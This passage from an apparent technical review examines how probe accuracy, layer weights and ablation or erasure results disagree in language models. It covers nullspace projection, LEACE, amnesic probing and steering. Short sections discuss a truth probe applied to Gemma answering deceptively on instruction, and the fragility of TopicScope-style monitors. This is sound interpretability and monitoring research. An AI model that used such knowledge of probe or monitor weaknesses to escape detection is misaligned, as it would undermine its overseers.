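The finding about post-training is stronger because the comparison holds the task and method constant. It suggests that a gap profile measured on a base model may also apply to versions trained from it, at least for mathematics in these two families. The contrast between mathematics and trivia is harder to interpret because the mathematics problems also require much longer answers.

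The falls may also occur because a model is sensitive to any disturbance at that depth, so they do not establish Nepal and colleagues' interpretation that mathematical reasoning takes place in those layers. Qwen still wrote fluently without layer 23, which suggests that removing it did not cause general damage. Replacing the zeros with a mean, and adding a shuffled control, would test the interpretation more directly.

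### Why a small change can matter

Removing every layer in turn is slow, so researchers often compute the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output instead, which takes only one pass over the data. The similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, and researchers assume that a layer with a value near 1 does little.

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared it with the actual fall in accuracy. So that tasks with different guessing rates are comparable, they define a layer's relevance as the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears with it:

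$$\text{relevance}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy without the layer}-\text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}-\text{chance}} .$$

If accuracy without the layer is below chance, the numerator counts as zero. For example, if chance is 25% and accuracy falls from 65% to 45%, the relevance is 0.5.

Across ten tasks, larger changes of direction went with larger falls in accuracy, but the correlation was only moderate in Pythia (−0.46) and weak in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15). Cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Many layers have similar effects, so their exact order means little, but a random ranking of the 28 layers would have been wrong hardly more often (96.4%). In the most striking case, layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of its input, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average.

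Hinostroza and colleagues also prove an extreme case of this. For any data set without repeated inputs, they construct a transformer that answers everything correctly, but gets every answer wrong if the layer that changes its input least is removed. That layer's change can be arbitrarily small. It matters because later layers amplify it, while the other layers make large changes in directions that do not affect the answer. The same argument applies to any measure based on the size of a layer's output, and it is a reason not to treat the typical size of a layer's contribution to a probe as a guide to what the model needs.

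A layer's relevance also varies with the task, which cosine similarity mostly fails to show. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered its performance by 41% on mathematics and about 1% on programming. Removing one layer can also make another more or less important, so when Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B step by step, they measured relevance again after each removal. The average score was 67.5 when they chose layers by accuracy on each task's training data and 59.5 when they chose by cosine similarity, against 70.0 for the intact model. Choosing by accuracy took 4.6 hours of computing on average, compared with nine minutes for cosine similarity.

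Amplification by later layers is not the only way a small change can matter. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped single layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the output of each later layer changed, relative to its original size:

$$\frac{\lVert u_k-u'_k\rVert}{\lVert u_k\rVert}.$$

The experiment used ten mathematics problems and took the largest value over all tokens and problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed later layers considerably. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers little, but affected the prediction about as much as skipping one in the first half. The layers in the second half seem to adjust the next-word prediction directly, without supplying input for further computation.

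Csordás and colleagues then skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effect on the tokens after it. With few exceptions, skipping a layer in the second half now had hardly any effect. Whether a late layer looks important can therefore depend on which tokens it is skipped for. Skipping it only while the model reads a question may show no loss, although skipping it while the model writes the answer would. A late layer can also change the hidden state that a probe reads at the question's last token without changing much of what the model writes later.

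## Where a property is easiest to read and where deleting it does most damage

Removing a whole layer deletes everything the layer computes, so it cannot show whether the model needed the particular property that a probe reads there. A narrower intervention keeps every layer and deletes only the direction in the hidden state that the probe uses. One can then compare, layer by layer, how well a probe reads the property and how much deleting it harms the model. These two measures often peak at different layers, but the interpretation depends on whether the deletion removed the property.

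### Deleting the direction a probe reads

Let $\hat v$ be the probe's read-out $v$, scaled to length one. Projecting it out of the hidden state at layer $\ell$ gives

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell-(h_\ell\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v .$$

The layer score $v\cdot h'_\ell$ is then zero for every example, while everything at right angles to $v$ stays the same. Inside a finished layer-weighting probe, this lowers AUROC by exactly the zeroing gap, because both changes delete the term $\alpha_\ell s_\ell$. The projection adds something new only in the running model, where the later layers receive $h'_\ell$. Leaving out normalisation, the score of a later layer $k$ becomes

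$$s'_k=(s_k-s_\ell)+\sum_{j=\ell+1}^{k}v\cdot(u'_j-u_j).$$

The bracketed term is what the layers after $\ell$ add along $v$ in the intact model, and the sum is the change in their output. Later layers may therefore restore the property.

Researchers usually take a large fall in the model's performance as evidence that the model needs the property, and little or no fall as evidence that it does not. Both inferences assume that the projection removed the property from the layer. In June 2026, Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the hidden states after the deletion. The models were small four-layer networks, including transformers, recurrent networks and Mamba, which uses a running memory instead of attention. They had learned tasks such as parity (whether the number of ones so far is odd) and bracket nesting (how many brackets are currently open).

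The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 runs. In the last layer of Mamba on parity, accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% after it.

Jiang explains the result with a hidden state that holds a label $y$ twice, $h=(y,y)$, and a probe that reads the first copy. Deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0,y)$, so the old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy. If the model also reads the first copy, its performance collapses even though the label is still there. If it reads the second copy, its performance doesn't change, even though it may depend on the label completely. Neither result shows whether the model needs the label. Layers A and B in the three-layer example were copies in the same sense, and refitting the probe here corresponds to retraining without a layer there.

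### Removing everything a linear probe can read

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already warned that one projection is not enough. Their remedy, iterative nullspace projection, repeats the deletion:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states at one layer.
2. Project the probe's direction out of all the hidden states.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
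4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

(A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors to which it gives a score of zero.) Each new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so after $m$ rounds with a yes-or-no property the combined deletion is

$$h'=h-\sum_{j=1}^{m}(h\cdot\hat w_j)\,\hat w_j ,$$

where $\hat w_j$ is the direction from round $j$. A property with more than two values loses several directions per round.

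Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to remove gender from word vectors. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy, so the method removes only what a linear probe can read.

Deleting a trained probe's direction $\hat v$ usually leaves the property partly readable by a linear classifier. *LEACE* (2023), which introduces an erasure method of that name, proves that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, under cross-entropy or any other convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean. For a yes-or-no property whose class means differ by $\delta$, deleting $\hat v$ changes the difference to $\delta-(\delta\cdot\hat v)\hat v$, which is zero only if $\hat v$ points along $\delta$. A trained probe usually points elsewhere because it also compensates for noise that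 the coordinates share. In the two-copy example, the means differ along the diagonal, so deleting the diagonal removes the difference by turning $(y,y)$ into $(0,0)$.

Removing a single direction can therefore be enough if it is the right one. Mean projection removes the difference between class means. LEACE also accounts for how the coordinates vary together, which keeps the average change to the hidden states as small as possible. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one mean projection hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method and changed the other word vectors less.

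However, some linear information can remain even when the class means are equal. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still have an AUROC above chance. Suppose every negative example scores 0, while 90% of positive examples score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both classes have a mean of 0, but the AUROC is 0.9.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of pairing this erasure with a test of the model's behaviour. They used the iterative method to delete linguistic properties from BERT's hidden states, then measured how well the model still predicted words. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. As a second control, they supplied the correct label again and retrained the output stage. If performance recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage.

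A probe predicted whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Deleting that information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Deleting coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 94% to 62%, while the random control lowered it to 90%. Across six properties, Spearman's rho between probe accuracy and the damage from deletion was about 0.09, though six points are too few to estimate a correlation well.

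The damage also depends on how cleanly the method deletes the property. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the experiments. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any deletion.

| Deleted property | Iterative method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
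|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For the first two properties, the iterative method needed more than 760 projections on hidden states with 768 dimensions. Random deletions of that size did even more harm, so those results can't show whether BERT uses the properties. Mean projection needed only 12 to 45 directions, and deleting as many random directions had almost no effect. Its results still support the conclusion that BERT uses this information, but the estimated effect is much smaller, falling from 21 points to 7 for coarse parts of speech.

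### Erasing parity from two pretrained models

Jiang applied the iterative method to Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has 24 layers. After their general pretraining, Jiang trained both models further on parity. The relative drop is the share of above-chance accuracy that the deletion removes, which is essentially what Hinostroza and colleagues call relevance.

Deleting up to 256 directions at a layer where the probe read parity well lowered Pythia's score on this measure by 0.71 and Mamba's by 0.89. Deleting random subspaces of the same size lowered the scores by only 0.024 and 0.013. The small drops from deleting the single probe direction at the last layer, 0.036 for Pythia and 0.0002 for Mamba, are therefore not proof that neither model needs parity information.

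This is good evidence that the small single-direction drops were misleading, although the exact sizes are uncertain. The results varied widely over the four seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 and 0.19. The erasure was also incomplete, since a new probe still reached 54% in Pythia and 64% in Mamba, against a chance level of 50%. Across all the pretrained experiments, erasure reduced a probe to chance in only 4 of 16 runs. Jiang therefore treats the measured drops as lower bounds on the drops that complete erasure would cause.

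The deleted subspace may have held other useful information. A random subspace of the same size may not contain the same amount of the hidden states' variation. Repeating the experiment with LEACE would be a cleaner test because parity is a yes-or-no property, so LEACE would need to delete only one direction to equalise the class means.

In one of the small Mamba models, 23 deletions reduced the probe's accuracy to chance, but the model still solved parity perfectly. This zero drop in the model's accuracy is more informative than the earlier ones because linear probes could no longer read the property at that layer. The model must have used it in some other form or computed it again later. This was the only such case, so it is weak evidence about Mamba in general.

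### Comparing the two peaks

For bracket nesting, Jiang measured both curves at every layer of three pretrained models. Layers are numbered from 0, and the drops are relative, in per cent, with standard deviations over four seeds.

| Model | Probe is most accurate at | Drop there | Deletion does most damage at | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Layer 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | Layer 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
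| Pythia-410M | Layer 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | Layer 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | Layer 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | Layer 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In all three models, the damage peaked at an earlier layer than probe accuracy did. The difference is clearest in Mamba, where the drop almost disappeared over the last four layers while the probe became slightly more accurate. In Pythia-160M, the two drops differ by about 12 points, but with only four seeds, the standard error of that difference is about 10.

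The layer where Pythia's probe accuracy peaks is also partly arbitrary, because accuracy was close to its maximum from layer 6 onward. Elsewhere in the study, Jiang breaks such near-ties by taking the earliest layer within half a point of the best. That rule puts the readable layer in Pythia-160M between layers 6 and 10, depending on the seed, and this range includes the layer where deletion did most damage.

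This sweep deleted only one direction per layer, so it measures how sensitive the model is to losing that direction, not whether the model depends on nesting-depth information at that layer. A late layer can matter a lot even if deleting one direction there does little damage. Jiang copied Mamba's hidden state at layer 22 from one input into a run on another, at the position where the model gives its answer, and this restored 98% of the difference in the correct answer's logit.

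Measuring how much a model needs a property at each layer would require erasing that property completely at every layer. Elazar and colleagues attempted this in BERT with coarse parts of speech. When the input included the word BERT had to predict, deletion did the most damage at layer 11, a loss of 41 points relative to the random control, although probes read the property with more than 80% accuracy at every layer. When the word was hidden, the damage was concentrated around layer 3 and at layer 12, while probes read the property accurately only near the end. Tenney and colleagues had used probes alone to place parts of speech in BERT's early layers.

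The layer where erasure does the most damage can depend on the erasure method. When *LEACE* repeated the test with the word visible, the LEACE method did the most damage at layer 11 and the iterative method at layer 6. The iterative method had removed 360 dimensions and LEACE only 17, so much of the damage at layer 6 may have been unrelated to parts of speech.

Later layers can also recover a deleted property, much as they compensate for a removed layer. After Elazar and colleagues deleted parts of speech at one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *LEACE* therefore erases the property at every layer in turn, fitting each deletion to the hidden states that the earlier deletions produce. Erasing parts of speech this way in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per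 byte of text, while random deletions left it at 0.69. This is strong evidence that the model uses parts of speech somewhere, but the layers can't be compared because the property is erased at all of them.

### Steering

Researchers can also add a direction instead of deleting it and see whether the model's output changes, which is called steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, did this with emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a probe read emotion best at layer 27, the last layer, while steering worked best around layer 20. The order was reversed in MiniCPM, so probe accuracy does not always peak after the layer where interventions work best.

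Steering towards joy was reportedly about 26 times as effective at the better depth, but this figure compares adding the direction at four layers with adding it only at layer 27. Adding it at layer 18 alone had an effect of 0.15, with an interval that just included zero, compared with 0.02 at layer 27. The peaks probably differ, but by much less than the 26-fold figure suggests.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found a milder version of this in a language model that generates text by diffusion, filling in many words at once. Probes were most accurate from layer 8 onward, but steering at layers 5 to 7 changed the share of positive texts by 74 percentage points, compared with 60 at layers 9 to 11. The paper attributes this to earlier changes passing through more layers, which can amplify them. This would also make deletions more damaging at earlier layers, whether or not the model relies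 on the property more there.

### Predicting behaviour and choosing where to edit

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025), Agarwal, Jian and colleagues tested whether models with more accurate syntax probes also handle syntax better, as they might if probe accuracy reflected what a model uses. They studied 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on each other, using the model's most readable layer. They then measured how often the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an almost identical ungrammatical one.

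None of the three probes significantly predicted overall performance across the models. They explained at most 5% of the variance, after adjustment for the number of predictors. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at four difficult constructions where one link between words should matter, such as the link between a subject and its verb. In three of them, for most models, the probe's result on the link matched the model's result on the sentence (both right or both wrong) in only 40 to 60% of cases. Chance alone would produce about this much agreement. For example, if each succeeds 70% of the time and the two are independent, they will match 58% of the time.

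Two probes did predict performance on agreement between pronouns and the words they refer to. But a control probe trained on similarities between word meanings predicted performance on a different grammar test, so an isolated correlation is not convincing. Overall accuracy also ranged only from about 78 to 86% across models, which left little variation for any probe to explain. The study compared models instead of layers and deleted nothing, so it shows that probe accuracy is a poor predictor of behaviour, but not that the models don't use the information the probes detect.

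Methods that intervene in the model can also disagree with each other. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared causal tracing with model editing on 652 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J. Causal tracing is the noise-and-restore method that Zhang and Nanda applied to GPT-2 XL. Editing changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a Spanish university is in Sweden.

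Tracing results barely predicted where edits would succeed, although one would expect an edit to work best where tracing locates the fact. At layer 6, the editing method's default, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and the tracing result explained only 1.6%. The two together explained 94.8%.

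Part of the reason may be that editing worked almost everywhere, with success above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods and goals, where tracing added at most about 3 percentage points. The largest gain came when they edited the model to give the right answer despite the noise, which is the task closest to tracing. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact and editing success shows where a change can override it, so a layer can be good for editing without having stored the fact.

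### Checks to make before interpreting a drop

The easiest check is to refit the probe on the hidden states after the deletion and report its accuracy next to the drop. The new probe should use only the layer where the deletion was made. A layer-weighting probe could recover the property from earlier layers, which the deletion does not change, and make a successful deletion look like a failure.

The probe and the deletion also have to act on the same vector, and standard software can hide a mismatch. A Mamba layer returns its own output and the earlier running sum separately, so saving only the sum gives a vector that is one layer behind. For Pythia, the usual option for saving hidden states returns the last state after the final normalisation, while a deletion normally acts before that normalisation. Jiang at first concluded that pretrained Mamba had no fragile layer, then traced this result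 to such a mismatch. After the correction, Mamba had the largest drop of the three models.

If training divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, as in *Shared Doubt*, one has to divide each entry of $v$ by the same standard deviation before projecting it out of the original hidden state. The resulting direction can put most of its weight on coordinates that hardly vary. In pretrained Mamba on parity, the hidden states varied no more along this direction than along a random one, so the tiny drop from deleting it was uninformative.

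Finally, every drop needs to be compared with the drop from deleting random subspaces of equal size at the same layer. In the parity experiments with one deleted direction, deleting the probe's direction did no more damage than deleting a random one in 22 of Mamba's 24 layers and 10 of Pythia's 12. For larger deletions, the best approach is to plot the drop against the number of deleted directions and compare layers at a fixed number where deleting random directions is still harmless. In the small bracket models, deleting 32 random directions lowered the transformer's relative accuracy by only 0.04, but deleting 100 lowered it by 0.59.

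## What a disagreement between weight and ablation shows

A drop that passes these checks can still conflict with the layer weight or with the gap from another kind of ablation. Each conflict has a few likely causes, which one more measurement can usually distinguish.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Large weight, small gap | Other layers hold the same information, or the layer has small activations | Multiply the weight by the standard deviation of the layer's score. A small product points to small activations. If it is large, zero the layer together with its neighbours; a large group gap points to redundancy |
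| Small weight, large gap | The layer has large activations, or it supplies something no other layer has | Compute the same product, then retrain without the layer. Only unique information leaves a clearly positive retraining gap |
| Large weight, negative gap | The layer holds a cue that does not transfer, or the probe has overfitted | Measure the gap on held-out examples from the training distribution. It is positive there if the cue merely fails to transfer, and negative there too if the probe has overfitted |
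| Zeroing and swapping disagree | Swapping adds noise, or zeroing shifts the average score | Compare the AUROC gaps, which ignore the shift. Any difference that remains is swap noise |
| Gap in the probe, none in the model | The model does not use what the probe reads, or later layers compensate | Hold the later layers at their original outputs and measure the direct effect |
| Gap in the model, none in the probe | The layer does general work that the probe does not read, or the model is fragile at that depth | Ablate the layer on unrelated tasks, and compare with a shuffled replacement of the same size |
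| Weights and gaps agree | The probe relies on the layers with large weights, or the agreement comes from the arithmetic and from smooth profiles | Compare the weights with the gaps of an equal-weight probe |

Several causes can be present at once, so the table is a place to start and not a complete diagnosis.

### Large weight, small gap

Small activations explain the extreme weights on the last layers of the speech models in SUPERB, but they can't explain every case. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) examined a language model in which twelve layers build a state and twelve more predict the next token from it. Each prediction layer reads a learned mixture of the twelve state layers' outputs. The study measured each output's share of the mixture by the size of its weighted contribution, so a large weight on small activations would not count as a large share.

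The first eleven outputs made up 44 to 61% of the mixture, depending on the group of prediction layers. Yet when one prediction layer read only the twelfth output, the loss rose by at most 0.037 nats per token (a nat is a unit of log-probability), probably because the residual stream carries much of the same information from layer to layer. But the other prediction layers still read their full mixtures and may have partly compensated for the missing outputs.

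The average gap can also be small when ablation does serious damage on a few examples. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studied OLMoE, a language model whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that weights them for each token. Removing the seven experts with the highest weights in a layer raised the median loss by less than 0.02 nats in all six layers tested. But at layer 15, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats at one position in twenty. Anyone who wants to drop a layer from a monitor should therefore check the change on each example as well as the average gap.

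A test for redundancy compares the gap of a group of layers with the sum of their separate gaps. If the group's gap is larger, the layers can stand in for one another, as the two copies did in the three-layer example. The group's gap can also be smaller, as *Accordion* (2026) shows in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing what three adjacent layers added on the second pass had only 15 to 33% of the summed effect of removing each layer's contribution separately. For layers spaced four apart, the figure was 96 to 103%. Removing all of layers 10 to 12 did 3.6 thousandths of a nat of damage, less than the average of 6.6 for removing just one of them. Part of a single layer's gap in a running model is probably damage to neighbouring layers that no longer get their usual input.

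Opposing effects within one layer can also produce a small gap. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how often a model takes a shortcut based on names in its input. Blocking attention from a marker token to the name in layer 16 alone cut the rate by 41.2 percentage points, but disabling all of that layer's attention heads cut it by less than five. Some of the heads promote the name and others work against it, so their effects probably cancel when all of them are disabled.

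### Small weight, large gap: learned weights inside a model

Javadov provides the clearest case of a small weight with a large gap. The model is a 28-layer version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, trained from scratch with Block Attention Residuals. In this design, each part of a layer reads a weighted average of earlier states. These weights are part of the model rather than a probe, so removing a source changes the model's own computation.

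Javadov grouped the sources into the starting vectors, the most recently finished block of layers, older blocks, and the current state. The prompts listed two to four names, each with a value, and asked for the value of one name. The model chose among four answers and was right 54% of the time. The table shows the average weight of each source and how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell when Javadov removed that source.

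| Source | Weight in attention | Gap in attention | Weight in perceptrons | Gap in perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

In the perceptrons, the starting vectors had less than half the weight of the current state but five times its gap. Spearman's rho does not reveal this, since it is 0.8 in both kinds of module, where the rankings by weight and by gap differ only in the order of the top two sources. With four sources, a random order reaches 0.8 or more one time in six. A rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps, so it is best to plot the gaps against the weights as well.

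Part of the mismatch comes from averaging. The weight of 0.228 is an average over all depths, but almost the entire gap of 6.38 arose in the first third of the layers. Removing the starting vectors from the perceptrons in the other two thirds did not hurt performance. The weight was also measured only at the last token of correctly answered prompts, while the ablation had no such restriction. A fairer comparison would use the same layers, tokens and examples for both.

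Scale may contribute as well. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the original version of this design. With $x_i$ for source $i$ and $q$ for a learned vector, the input to a layer is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\big(q\cdot \text{norm}(x_i)\big).$$

The weights depend on the normalised sources but multiply the original ones, so a source's size affects its contribution but not its weight. If the starting vectors were three times as large as the current state, they would contribute more at their weight of 0.23 than the current state does at 0.60. Javadov does not report these sizes. The starting vectors may instead supply information about the tokens in a form that the early perceptrons cannot get elsewhere. Measuring the sizes and then retraining without the starting vectors would distinguish the two explanations.

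The most recent block had almost no gap in either kind of module, perhaps because other pathways replace the information it carries. Removing it together with the older blocks would test this.

**The control model.** The second model in Javadov's comparison is the converted transformer, whose weights come from a fixed formula and ignore the input. If a module has $S$ sources, the current state gets

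$$\frac{e^3}{S-1+e^3},$$

which is 0.953 for two sources and 0.742 for eight. The average over the model is 0.840, exactly what Javadov measured. A plot of these weights would look like a finding about the model, although it contains only the formula.

Even here, where the sources ranked in the same order by weight and by gap, the weights did not determine the size of the gaps. The current state had the same weight in attention modules and perceptrons, but removing it produced a gap of 2.64 in attention modules and 8.82 in perceptrons.

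Javadov concludes that average weights can help choose which pathways to test but are not evidence of a mechanism. The study supports this warning well. Its findings about which source matters where are less certain because they come from one trained model and one artificial task.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found both kinds of mismatch between weight and influence in a two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves from a list of 128 numbers. One attention head gave its largest weight, 0.101, to the 11th number, which was not among the ten most influential when Konda copied values between inputs. The most influential was the 31st, which had a weight below 0.01. Some mismatch is to be expected because the weights come from one head, while copying values measures the effect through the whole model.

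### Negative gaps and conflicting ablations

If a layer has a large weight and a negative gap, the probe learned to rely on it but would do better without it. Late layers that hurt transfer to other languages are one example.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) shows that a negative gap can also occur when the language and subject stay the same. Its probes combine one feature from each layer to detect whether a model answered from memory or from a document it was given. The study retrained the probes with one layer left out at a time. No removal lowered the AUROC by more than 0.006, so the layers were largely redundant. In Qwen 7B, removing the layer that the paper names as the best single one raised the AUROC by 0.060. Training and test examples came from the same data, so the cause is unlikely to be a cue that fails to transfer. The paper attributes such improvements to noise in some layers'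 features. A layer that scores well alone may therefore not help a combined probe.

When zeroing and swapping disagree, the ranking of the layers is usually more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* compared replacing a layer's output with zeros and with its average, and found that the two methods ranked layers similarly but produced gaps of different sizes. The sizes also varied with the random seed. Replacing the last state layer with its average raised the loss by 2.38 nats in one training run and 0.71 in another. When a few layers dominate a probe, the rankings can differ too, and the zeroing gap is then the better guide.

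### One language model, two rankings of its layers

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) shows how much a layer's gap can depend on the detector that reads that layer. Its system, TopicScope, labels every token of a response with one of seven topics, such as legal or healthcare, while the model is still generating the response. TopicScope reads the last ten layers of the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

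A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, first converts the hidden state at each layer into 16,384 features, few of which are active at once. A detector takes 150 of these features per layer as input, chosen by one of two rules. Summation keeps the features with the largest total activation. The F-statistic keeps those whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to its spread within a topic. Mallagundla and Patel trained a recurrent network (GRU), a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) and a small transformer as detectors on each selection.

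They then zeroed all of one layer's features and measured how much the overlap fell. For each topic, overlap is the number of tokens that both the detector and the true labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The table gives the results for the larger Gemma model. The last column is the share of tokens in Gemma's own responses that the detector labelled with a topic the user had asked about.

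| Detector and rule | Overlap, intact (%) | Largest drop from one layer | Sum of the ten drops | Requested topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, summation | 77.7 | 32.5 | 124.9 | 69.4 |
| GRU, F-statistic | 93.1 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 95.3 |
| ConvNeXt, summation | 86.0 | 7.9 | 46.5 | 75.8 |
| ConvNeXt, F-statistic | 91.5 | 5.1 | 26.1 | 90.4 |
| Transformer, summation | 85.0 | 10.0 | 60.1 | 90.2 |
| Transformer, F-statistic | 90.5 | 2.5 | 16.6 | 96.3 |

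Zeroing layer 29 lowered the GRU's score by 32.5 points under summation, while zeroing any single layer under the F-statistic lowered it by at most 1.2 points. Both experiments used the same hidden states from Gemma, so the 32.5-point drop shows that one detector depended on layer 29. It does not show that Gemma stores topic information there.

The ten drops for that detector add up to 124.9 points, more than its entire overlap of 77.7, so zeroing one layer must also impair the detector's use of the other layers. This is probably because features chosen for their large total activation are rarely all zero at once, so the GRU gets an input unlike any in its training. Topic-specific features, by contrast, are often zero anyway. Replacing a layer's features with those from another token would test this explanation.

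Mallagundla and Patel warn that a detector that relies on one layer is vulnerable if that layer's signal shifts. The GRU with summation fits this warning, since it did far worse on Gemma's own text than on the text it was trained on. The ConvNeXt with summation fits less well, because it lost at most 7.9 points when any one layer was ablated, yet labelled only 75.8% of Gemma's tokens with a requested topic. Low dependence on single layers therefore does not guarantee good transfer. Each detector also had only one random seed, and another seed might change which layer matters most.

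These detectors have no layer weights, so Mallagundla and Patel computed the nearest equivalent, each layer's attribution share. They multiplied each input feature by the gradient of the correct topic's logit, took absolute values, and added them up within each layer. The method ranked features well within a layer. Zeroing the ten highest-ranked features lowered the score by up to 10.3 points, while zeroing the ten lowest lowered it by at most 0.16.

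Across layers, the shares did not reliably predict the drops from ablation. A layer with large activations gets a large share whether or not the detector needs it, and summation selects features with large activations. Taking absolute values may make the shares even less reliable, because two features that push the logit in opposite directions both add to the share, although zeroing both may change nothing. The researchers therefore ranked layers by their drops.

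In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026), Guo, Li and Chen measured a similar mismatch for single features in four models. For each feature, they fitted a linear probe that predicts the log-probability of the model's answer from the feature's strength at the last token, then changed the feature and measured the real effect. For features with large coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of adding a small amount of the feature. One cause is that the coefficient also includes the effects of everything that varies with the feature.

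When Guo and colleagues removed single features, the probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for gradients. Many features are active only at earlier tokens, which the probe does not read, so it often predicted no change. Those predictions counted as errors, but the probe did not usually predict the wrong direction. Its coefficients are still poor predictors of what an intervention will do.

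### When the probe and the model disagree

If disabling a layer inside the probe hurts the probe, but removing that layer from the model does not hurt the model, the model may not be using what the probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this with features in a single layer. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a published truth probe. They ranked the features of layer 20 by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them.

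When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that ranked high on both lists, 13 to 27% of the answers flipped. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The probe's output, however, shifted more when they removed the probe-only features (24%) than when they removed the shared ones (5%). Measuring how the same ablation affects both the answers and the probe separates features that are merely readable from those the model uses.

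The contrast was weaker in a repetition over five seeds, where the shared features flipped 10.5% of the answers and the probe-only features flipped 5.9%. The probe-only features therefore had some influence, but less than the shared ones. The 16 features chosen by both probe weight and activation flipped 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 chosen by weight alone. This further supports multiplying a layer weight by the spread of the layer's score before interpreting it.

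A model can also leave readable information partly unused. In Konda's model, a new probe on 20 neurons separated the two classes of curves with an AUROC of 0.992, while the model's own weights on the same neurons reached 0.956.

Self-repair can produce the same pattern in a layer that the model uses, but then the layer's direct effect is large. If the direct effect is also small, the model probably makes little use of the layer on this task.

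The reverse pattern, a gap in the model but none in the probe, is common in early layers. *TACTICL* (2026) tested TabPFNv2, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, on 47 data sets with every possible combination of layers deleted. It then averaged each layer's effect over all combinations of the other layers to get the layer's Shapley value. This measure detects a layer's effect even when other layers can substitute for it, because some of the combinations lack those substitutes. Deleting the first layer did the most damage. Every later layer depends on the first one's output, so this result would be much the same for any property and does not show where a particular property is represented.

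### When weights and gaps agree

Agreement between the weights and the zeroing gaps also needs checking, because a correlation with the weights is built into the gaps. The equal-weight probe of Kyriakou and colleagues is the best available control.

Weights that depend on the input can agree with the gaps for another reason. The softmax forces them to sum to one, so a layer that needs little from any source still has to put its weight somewhere. Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals*, prove when this concentrates the weight on one source. Suppose a layer needs its input to stay within a distance of 0.1 of some default state. One source lies within 0.1 of that state, and all the others lie at least 1 away in a common direction. Then the nearby source must get at least

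$$\frac{1-0.1}{1+0.1}\approx 0.82$$

of the weight. Removing that source and rescaling the rest would push the input far from the default and could cause a large gap. The source would have a large weight and a large gap while supplying nothing specific to the input.

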